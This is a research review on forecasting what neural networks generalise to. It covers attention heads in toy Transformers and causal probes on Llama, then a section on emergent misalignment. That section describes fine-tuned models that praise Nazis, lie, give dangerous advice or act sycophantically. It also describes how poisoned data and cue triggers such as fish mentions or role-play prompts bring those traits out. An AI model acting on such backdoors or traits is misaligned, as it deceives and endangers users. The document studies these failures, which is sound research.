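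They trained 270 Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in width, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Every network labelled at least 99% of held-out familiar strings correctly, so accuracy on these strings could not help predict the nesting score.

The nesting scores were 0% for 66 networks, 61 of which had one layer, and at least 90% for 28 networks, all with two or three layers. Only 53% of the networks settled at a score below 20% or above 80%, so many followed neither rule consistently. The networks' answers do form clusters, but rule-following was less all-or-nothing than Li and colleagues describe.

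### Attention heads as predictors

A Transformer layer contains several *attention heads*. For each position in the input, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. These classifiers give their answer at an end marker after the last parenthesis, so Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigned for that marker.

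A position *violates* nesting if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In `())))(`, the last four positions violate nesting. A head *tracks violations* on a string if some threshold separates the weights it gives violating positions from the weights it gives the others. For example, it might give each of the last four positions a weight of 0.2 and each of the first two a weight of 0.05. A head that gives the violating positions lower weights also counts, as long as a threshold separates the two groups. A head is *hierarchical* if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

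A network that only compares totals does not need to track where violations occur. Li and colleagues therefore expected networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head had a nesting score above 50%. The sign missed many others, since only 68% of the networks with a score above 50% had a hierarchical head. The 96% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because two-layer networks rarely followed the equal-count rule anyway, with only 2% of them having a nesting score below 20%.

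In an appendix, Li and colleagues report a stricter test on networks held out from the fitting. The task was to rank networks in the nesting cluster above the rest, scored by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. Besides the hierarchical heads, they tried a classifier trained on five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, none of which involved violations. The baseline used only the network's depth, width and weight decay.

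| Predictor | Unseen networks, familiar settings | Unseen networks, unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already tested other networks with the same settings on the new strings, the settings alone give the best forecast. If nobody has tested that combination of depth and weight decay, the settings are almost useless, but the internals still help.

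The first column includes one-layer networks, which were easy to rank because they never learned nesting and never had a hierarchical head. The second column excludes them, since a setting can be scored only if some, but not all, of its networks follow nesting. Excluding them probably explains much of the drop for the hierarchical heads, because that predictor needs no fitting and so can't be hurt by poor transfer between settings.

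The simple statistics predicted slightly better than the heads. Knowing about nesting helped the researchers find a sign that people can understand, but it did not make the predictions more accurate. However, the statistics need a set of networks whose behaviour on new strings is already known, whereas a head supports a guess about a single network because its pattern suggests which rule to expect.

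### Turning statements into questions

The second test used models that turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) had studied this task with the same training set-up. A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules move the same word in the training examples, but they move different words in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary there produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

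Li and colleagues examined 79 such models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. All were perfect on familiar sentences. They also had the same settings, so essentially only the random seed could explain the differences between them. This time the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

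Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the rule. Always predicting the main-clause rule would therefore have been right for 67% of the models, and predicting it only for models with the head would have been right for about 72%, a small improvement. The head was a better predictor of which models belonged to the main-clause cluster, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on held-out models.

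The way the head was defined may explain the weak result. In familiar sentences the main clause's auxiliary always comes first, so a head that finds the first auxiliary also qualifies. Based on the figures, 14 of the 26 models that did not mostly follow the main-clause rule had a qualifying head. The parenthesis task does not have this problem, because familiar strings with unequal counts contain violations that a head can track.

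The training data can sometimes predict a model's rule better than its internals can. Qin and colleagues also had their models copy plain statements, and varied which ones. When none of the statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn sentence, all 50 models failed to learn the main-clause rule. When nearly all did, most models learned it. With some mixtures, the outcome depended on the seed, so a forecaster would have to examine each model. In some runs, accuracy on new sentences kept rising and falling during training while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. A forecast for such a model might be out of date after a little more training.

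### A leftover cue

Of the 30 one-layer parenthesis classifiers trained without weight decay, 18 followed a rule that nobody had planned for. They labelled a new string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false if it began with a closing one. Their nesting score was about 55% because about 55% of the new strings began with a closing parenthesis.

These networks cannot have relied on the first symbol alone for familiar strings. Every true string in training begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do half of the false ones, so that cue would give only 75% accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the cue early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on strings like those in training. Two observations support this explanation. Many one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule seem to have used the first symbol earlier in training.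 And every one-layer network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts of a network, ended up with the equal-count rule.

A simpler description of the same behaviour would be that the network labels a string true if the counts are equal *and* the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This rule labels every familiar string correctly. On the new strings, where the counts are always equal, it gives the same answers as checking the first symbol alone. The network would be applying the equal-count rule plus the first step of the nesting rule, *o*(1) ≥ *c*(1), without needing to suppress anything.

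On either account, the cue decides every answer on new strings, but no test of the networks' answers to familiar strings could have revealed it. A partial-input baseline trained on only the first symbol would have shown that the cue was in the data, though not which networks would use it. The absence of hierarchical heads correctly suggested that these networks would not follow nesting, but it didn't indicate what they would do instead.

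### Heads that predict nesting and suppress it

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents the usual view that attention patterns can suggest hypotheses, but that an intervention such as ablation is needed to establish which patterns drive behaviour. Li and colleagues ran such a test by making every head spread its weight equally over all earlier positions, which removes any pattern and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

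They distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head. A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to violating positions. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to non-violating positions. All the new strings end with equal counts, so a sign-matching head gives more weight to their non-violating positions.

Both kinds of head were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. Removing the attention patterns lowered the nesting score of networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help carry out the rule. But it raised the score of networks with sign-matching heads, so those heads interfered with the rule even though they were more common in networks that followed it. Li and colleagues got the same result, with smaller effects, when they ablated one head at a time, and also when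 they replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

Li and colleagues identified the suppressing heads by their behaviour on new strings, but the forecast used heads classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, so the two groups are not quite the same. When heads were classified on familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to lower the nesting score. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. The suppression result still shows that a head's presence can predict a rule that the head doesn't help carry out, because the heads classified on new strings also predicted nesting, and 94% of the networks with such a head had a nesting score above 50%.

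The nesting score is also an imperfect measure of this effect because it counts "false" answers, so anything that pushes a network towards "false" looks like better nesting. A general push towards "false" should also have caused mistakes on familiar true strings, but accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

In the question-forming models, ablating the patterns of all the qualifying heads changed the preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

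Li and colleagues suggest two ways a head could predict a rule that it does not support: sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may malfunction on new strings. In either case, the same training history could produce both the heads and the rule. The researchers compare this with genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers, although nobody thinks the hair causes it.

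### What an ablation can establish

The effects of ablations on familiar strings poorly predicted their effects on new strings, with a correlation of only 0.24 across the networks. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but fail on new ones. They conclude that an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

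That correlation may be weak partly because of how it was measured. Accuracy on familiar strings started at 99% or more and hardly moved, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined this problem in GPT-2, which got 99.5% of a word-copying task right. Near such a ceiling, removing a head can greatly lower the model's confidence without changing its answers. Measuring the probability of the correct answer revealed differences that accuracy could hide, and it might also have revealed a closer link between performance on familiar and new strings.

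Positive ablation results also need care. Huang found five heads whose removal hurt copying much more than removing random heads did. But there was no reliable evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, so removing them may just have disrupted the model generally. A common programming shortcut also removed a mixture of all the heads in a layer instead of the intended one. The five most important heads identified with the shortcut included none of the five identified with the correct method.

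### Predicting single answers from causal features

A study of a much larger model favours causal features. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama 3 8B were correct. They changed the prompts for each of five tasks in two ways, without changing what the model had to do. The table shows one change per task and the model's accuracy before and after.

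| Task | What the model has to do | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Chinese names | 98% → 83% |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Prompt in another language | 90% → 86% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | 65% → 60% |
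| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages | 97% → 96% |

Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an account of how the model solves the task. In IOI, for example, the prompt might say that Alice and Bob were at work and Bob decided to give a book to someone. The correct answer is Alice. According to the account, the model first works out whether the name that occurs once is the first or the second of the pair, then outputs the name in that position. The method has four steps:

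1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Find the part of the model's activation that encodes the position. To do this, copy a candidate part from one prompt's run into another's and check whether the answer changes as the account predicts. If the second prompt is about Carol and Dan and its correct answer is Dan, copying "first" from the Alice prompt should change the answer to Carol. An algorithm searches for the part that does this most reliably.
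3. For a new prompt, copy the same part of its activation into the runs of several familiar prompts.
4. Measure how consistently those runs give the answer that the account predicts. If they do so consistently, predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

The second method, *value probing*, trains a simple classifier on the same part of the activation instead of copying it. The classifier learns from the familiar prompts to tell "first" from "second", and its confidence on a new prompt is the forecast. An activation near the boundary between the two values suggests that the model will answer wrongly. Value probing requires less computation than the first method because the model does not have to run again for every familiar prompt.

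Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with ordinary probes trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed versions and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With Chinese names in IOI, it reached an AUC-ROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence score. Value probing was less reliable and reached 0.611 on the same test.

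Counterfactual simulation had an advantage mainly when the prompts changed. On familiar prompts, a probe on the last word of the prompt did better on three of the five tasks. In another RAVEL test, all the examples in the prompt came from one country. With examples from Vietnam, which barely affected the model's accuracy, the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, where the model made many more mistakes, the confidence score's performance fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

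### The same methods on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested both causal methods on two newer models that judge whether a program is correct. The methods were used to predict whether a model's verdict was right after a change of programming language. For Qwen3-Coder, value probing had an AUC-ROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. For gpt-oss, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative. When trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks, both methods did worse than chance for Qwen3-Coder.

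They also distinguished controlling a verdict from predicting whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the chosen part of the activation from one run to another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but after a change of language, a classifier using this part did no better than one using random parts of the same size. Huang and colleagues had noticed something similar in early layers of Llama, where some parts strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these parts easily whether or not its final answer is right.

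A part's causal role therefore does not guarantee that it helps predict the model's rule. But where the causal methods helped, the choice of part mattered. For Qwen3-Coder, randomly chosen parts scored only 0.48 to 0.61.

### Does a predictive feature have to be a causal one?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. If they mean this as a general rule, the sign-matching heads are a counterexample. Otherwise the two studies are compatible, because they predict different things.

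Li and colleagues compare many networks and predict which rule each one learned. A sign is useful to them if it is more common in networks that learned one rule than in networks that learned another, even if it is a by-product of training that doesn't cause the network to follow the rule. Huang and colleagues study a single model and predict whether each of its answers is right. A by-product that is always present in that model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Their task requires a sign that changes when the computation goes wrong on a particular prompt, and the parts that carry out the computation are a sensible place to look for one.

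Neither group tested the other's claim. Li and colleagues did not compare causal and non-causal features as predictors for individual strings, and Huang and colleagues did not compare models that had learned different rules.

Other studies also find that the features that best predict a model's answer are not always the ones that cause it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "true" or "false". They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by their effect on the answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that were at the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, removing 16 that were at the top of only the probe's ranking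 changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that general-purpose truth probes detect falsehoods across many subjects, but that directions specific to one subject work better for changing the model's output. The feature that best predicts a failure may therefore be a poor one to use for fixing it. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

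For predicting a wrong goal, the choice between the two approaches matters more than the dispute about causes. If counterfactual simulation were applied to a network that follows the equal-count rule, the part of the activation that controls the answer would presumably encode "true" as strongly on the unbalanced string `())(()` as on familiar strings. Copying it into other runs would reliably make them answer "true", so the method would wrongly predict that the original answer was correct. The method is suited to detecting when a computation breaks down, which is closer to a capability failure. It may miss a network that competently applies the wrong rule, but comparing that network with others could reveal the rule.

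### Forecasts outside toy tasks

Li and colleagues had advantages that someone studying a real model would lack. They knew both candidate rules, could generate unlimited cases where the two rules give different answers, and could train hundreds of networks in about 25 hours of processor time. They expect interpretable patterns to be harder to find in larger models, where individual attention heads matter less.

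In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three standards that an interpretation should meet before it is used to evaluate a model. It should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong, reproducible across runs and small changes to the data, and able to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three. The third of these ratings seems too harsh given the results with parentheses, though it may be fair for larger models.

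Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in training all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to them could represent the profession or the gender, and the training data can't show which. The two readings lead to different forecasts for a sentence about a female doctor. The heads were ambiguous in the same way, since they could have been finding the first auxiliary or the main one. An internal measurement is useful for a forecast only if the rival explanations predict different results for it on familiar inputs.

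Lee and colleagues also propose using a model's internals to decide what to test. If the model represents profession and gender in overlapping ways, someone could write test sentences that separate them, even if nobody had thought of this bias before. They add that the forecaster should commit to a particular measure of overlap, since different measures predict different failures. They do not report an experiment that tests this proposal.

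Even a well-chosen measurement must be shown to correlate with the behaviour of interest in models whose behaviour is already known. Developers cannot train hundreds of copies of a frontier model, but they could train many small models and hope that the correlation also holds for the frontier model. The parenthesis classifiers offer limited support for this. The correlation held for unseen combinations of depth and weight decay, but all of those networks had two or three layers and had learned the same task.

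## Fine-tuned language models: predicting how a trained trait spreads

Developers and their customers often fine-tune existing language models, and this can affect much more than the behaviour they meant to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

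The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. Training on the same flawed code produced almost no broad misalignment when the requests said the code was for teaching.

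The original training data fits two rules equally well, one to write insecure code and the other to behave maliciously. Only questions about other subjects can show which rule a model learned. Many models do not learn the broader rule, so bad training data alone does not reliably predict broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, with more severe effects in larger models. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

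Researchers have tried to make better forecasts from four kinds of evidence, which differ in how much the forecaster has to know already:

| Evidence | What it predicts | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the trained domain | How often the trait appears in another domain | The fine-tuned model, and other models already tested in both domains |
| Internal features | Whether fine-tuning has made the model misaligned | The fine-tuned model's activations, and a feature known to matter |
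| Similarity between values | Which other values strengthen or weaken | Example answers for and against each value |
| The dataset's average activation | Whether a particular preference grows | The dataset, the untrained model and a preference to test for |

Most of the tests grade single answers or choices, so they provide little evidence about goals.

### A line from one domain to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. In other runs, they trained the models to be sycophantic by agreeing with users who were wrong. A separate language model judged the answers.

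Let *p* be the share of answers that show the trait in the trained domain, and *q* the share in another domain. They found that, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 16% into −1. Each pair of domains has its own constants α and β.

As an invented example, suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.7 for medicine and home repairs. If half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is −0.5, which corresponds to 31% of its home-repair answers being unsafe. If 84% of its medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.2, which corresponds to 58%.

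For 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted the results from all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. The learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly affected how far along the line a model ended up. Miller and colleagues had used the same transform to relate accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data, and their lines also held across model designs, training settings and amounts of data.

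Fitting existing results well is easier than forecasting new ones. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so some runs barely changed the model and others made nearly all its answers in the trained domain unsafe. Over such a wide range, the two rates would tend to rise together even if they were only fairly loosely related.

They also ran a stricter test, fitting the line to four models and using it to predict the fifth. Here an R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. A real forecaster would not know that average, so this baseline is hard to beat. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe answers had a negative R². The worst, −6.81, was for OLMo 3 7B when it was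 trained on sports and tested on cooking questions. The error was about 14 points, but the model's actual rates varied so little that their average was a much better prediction.

Sycophancy was about as common in the new domains as in the trained one, so predicting the same rate everywhere would probably have been nearly as accurate as using the fitted line.

The line also depends on which layers the fine-tuning changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, β for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also compared pairs of runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers in the trained domain. Where those rates were at least 50%, the run that changed the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers in other domains in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. Across all pairs, including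 those that had learned little, the median difference was only 2 points. A prediction based on a model's rate in the trained domain could therefore be far off if it ignored which layers had changed.

Unsafe advice is also a milder trait than the malice Betley and colleagues found. Of about 547,000 answers, 25.4% were unsafe by Mukherjee and colleagues' criteria, but only 4.3% were misaligned by Betley and colleagues' criteria. The straight-line relationship held with either set of criteria.

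### Cues that bring the trait out

A model can behave well or badly on almost the same question, depending on whether the question resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, in which the fish recipes contained poison and the rest were harmless. To measure how much the model relied on the fish cue, they asked it pairs of questions that were identical except that one mentioned fish or the sea.

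When fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, the model never gave a misaligned answer to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". The rate was also zero when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model answered factual questions without such cues as accurately as before, so it had kept its other abilities.

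Dubiński and colleagues put the fish in the training data deliberately, so they knew which cue to test. Their experiment with Betley and colleagues' insecure code is better evidence, because nobody had designed that dataset around a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When it was instructed to write its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code and given the same instruction.

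Some triggers share words with the training data but not meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes 90 answers consistent with Hitler's biography. During training, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, *inoculation prompting*, is meant to explain the odd answers so that the model does not generalise from them. Without the instruction, the trained models almost never said that their name was Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. They also said so in a substantial share of answers when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only instructions very close to that prompt had this effect.

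Someone who read the training data could have listed fish, Python formatting and the role-playing instruction as possible triggers before testing the models. The list would have been a good guide to where misbehaviour might appear, but not to how often. When given a prompt about preparing teaching materials, versions of GPT-4.1 trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for versions of GPT-4o. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", models from some training runs never produced Hitler, while models from others did so up to 90% of the time.

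### Persona features as an early warning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for signs of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and measured which features became more active on 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and picked those that caused misaligned answers when strengthened in the original model.

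A "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, was the most influential. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned versions suppressed the bad answers. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. However, the researchers had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models, so the perfect separation was not an independent test.

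In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although none of the sampled answers was misaligned at that point. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The feature correctly signalled that more data of the same kind would make the model misaligned. For the model trained on 5% bad data, though, it would have been a false alarm, unless that model misbehaved in situations the test did not cover. That is plausible, because Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when told to write Python strings. The two groups used different mixtures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Measuring the feature and trying the Python instruction on the same model could settle the matter.

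The method also relied on knowing which misbehaviour to look for. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried ranking the features using only their activity on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, where a person reading through them might have noticed it. But picking out the features that cause misbehaviour would require a way to recognise it.

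*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) later repeated the search in four open models. About 20% of the features selected by their descriptions caused misalignment when strengthened. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responded to attempts to make a chatbot harmful. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. But the features that rose most during fine-tuning were not generally the ones with the strongest effects, so the size of an increase is a poor guide to which features matter.

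They also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the influential features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning clearly changed behaviour when a language model had rewritten the same content as questions and answers. The form of the examples therefore seems to matter as well as their content. A forecaster who screened datasets for text that activates persona features would have raised false alarms about the human-written stories.

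Simpler internal measurements are less promising. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that neither gradient size nor the similarity between weight updates reliably coincided with the onset of misalignment.

### A forecast from the first training step

If the persona exists before fine-tuning, researchers might be able to find it without training any misaligned models. Nadaf tried this with one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf summarised these differences as a few directions, together called a *subspace*, for each of four domains. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces score below 0.001.

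Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions can cause misalignment in this model. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how to keep a trained trait from spreading.

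Nadaf's forecast uses a different measurement. For each test question, let *M* be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The forecast is the rate at which *M* would change if the model's weights moved in the direction of the first training step:

*R* = ∇*M* · *u*

∇*M* measures how *M* changes with each weight, and *u* is the direction of that step. If *R* is positive, the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

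The forecasts correlated well with the actual changes in *M* over up to 375 steps (0.77 to 0.80). But they mostly predicted which questions would be easy to shift by any fine-tuning, including the harmless educational version. A first step on ordinary chat pushed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. A judge rated freely written answers as misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time for models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-4o. The measurement could help someone choose which questions to test, but it would not have identified which dataset was dangerous.

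In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's alignment after narrow fine-tuning varied between questions. They could predict how well aligned its answers to the test questions would be from its activations on those questions before fine-tuning.

### Which values move together

Developers also fine-tune models to have good traits, and these can spread in unexpected ways too. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training on one value would affect others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two training methods. Each trained model then chose between two actions in scenarios where values conflicted.

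They scored each effect by how much of the possible change it achieved. If *a* is how well the model follows a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*′ is the same measure afterwards, the score is

- (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the value gets stronger
- (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it gets weaker

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8. The effect is 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap between 0.6 and the maximum score of 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would be an effect of −0.5, because the model would have lost half of its original score.

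The researchers predicted that values with similar representations would change together. The simplest representation is a list of numbers computed from a value's written description. The more successful ones come from the model's internals, such as the difference between its average activations on answers that support the value and on answers that oppose it. The researchers needed example answers for each value, but did not have to fine-tune a model on that value or test such a model first.

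Similarity between descriptions barely predicted the measured effects (rank correlation 0.05), while the best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Comparing the texts of the example answers, without using the model's activations, gave a result between the two. Examples of how a value applies were evidently much more informative than its name and definition.

No similarity measure could have reached a correlation of 1, because it gives each pair of traits a single score, while the effect of training depends on which trait is trained. For example, training on honesty might strengthen fairness more than training on fairness strengthens honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation at 0.89 by correlating the measured effects with a version that they had made equal in both directions. The correlation of 0.45 is about half that ceiling, so much of the variation remains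 unexplained.

It would also help to know how much of the 0.45 comes from specific pairs of values, since some values may rise after almost any training, and a forecaster could predict that without comparing representations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes baselines of this kind when it tests methods for predicting whether fine-tuning datasets will cause various kinds of misalignment. One ignores the dataset and predicts a failure if that kind of failure was usual in the training cases. Another predicts a failure if most other models fine-tuned on the same dataset developed it. The test covers 17 models and holds out the five most capable and some of the datasets, so a method has to predict the effect of new data on a new model.

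Liu and colleagues also used their similarities to predict whether a model would keep following its trained values. They trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a contrary answer into the conversation and tested whether the model still followed them. Models trained on more similar values were more likely to do so, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers measured similarity from descriptions instead, the correlation was only 0.12 and could easily have been chance.

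### Forecasting from the dataset before training

The most ambitious forecasts use only the new dataset and the model as it was before fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *From Data to Behavior*. They tested it mainly on datasets that make a model favour something the text does not seem to be about, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. People and language models had screened the examples, and found no obvious connection to the favoured thing. The method works as follows:

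1. Run each training example through the original model and record the activation at the last word or word fragment, in every layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset, which gives one list of numbers, **h**, per layer.
3. Ask the original model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of **h** to its own activation **a** in each layer: **a** + *s***h**, where *s* is the injection strength.
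4. Count how often the answer names the thing in question. That share is the forecast.

These are the results for Qwen3 14B, as percentages of answers:

| Favoured thing | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but missed most of the increase, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made New York much less popular (0.8%), so the drop probably had little to do with the bias in the dataset.

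Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the method with keyword searches and with a language model that read the data, neither of which detected anything. Predicting no change is another simple baseline. Across the four rows, it is off by 46 percentage points on average, compared with 41 for the method. The method did better at predicting the direction of change, getting three out of four right, but four cases are too few to establish much.

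A more serious problem is the choice of the strength *s*. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. With an average taken from only four of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2 and 0% at 3. Someone using the method on a new dataset wouldn't know the actual outcome, so they couldn't tell which forecast to believe.

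"Best" seems to mean the highest rate, not the most accurate forecast. In a test of unsafe answers, the forecast was 43.3% at a strength of 1 and 47.3% at a strength of 2. The true rate after fine-tuning was 41.9%, but the researchers reported the 47.3% forecast. If they always chose the highest rate, the method could never have predicted a fall, because a strength of 0 gives the original model's rate. That would explain the error about New York. A fairer test would set the strength on some datasets and then use it on others.

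The method has so far provided little evidence about emergent misalignment. It predicted that a model fine-tuned on insecure code would give unsafe answers 44.9% of the time, close to the actual rate of 45.4%. The original model's rate was 40.8%. But fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate even more, to 47.9%, so the flaws in the code don't seem to have caused the increase in this experiment.

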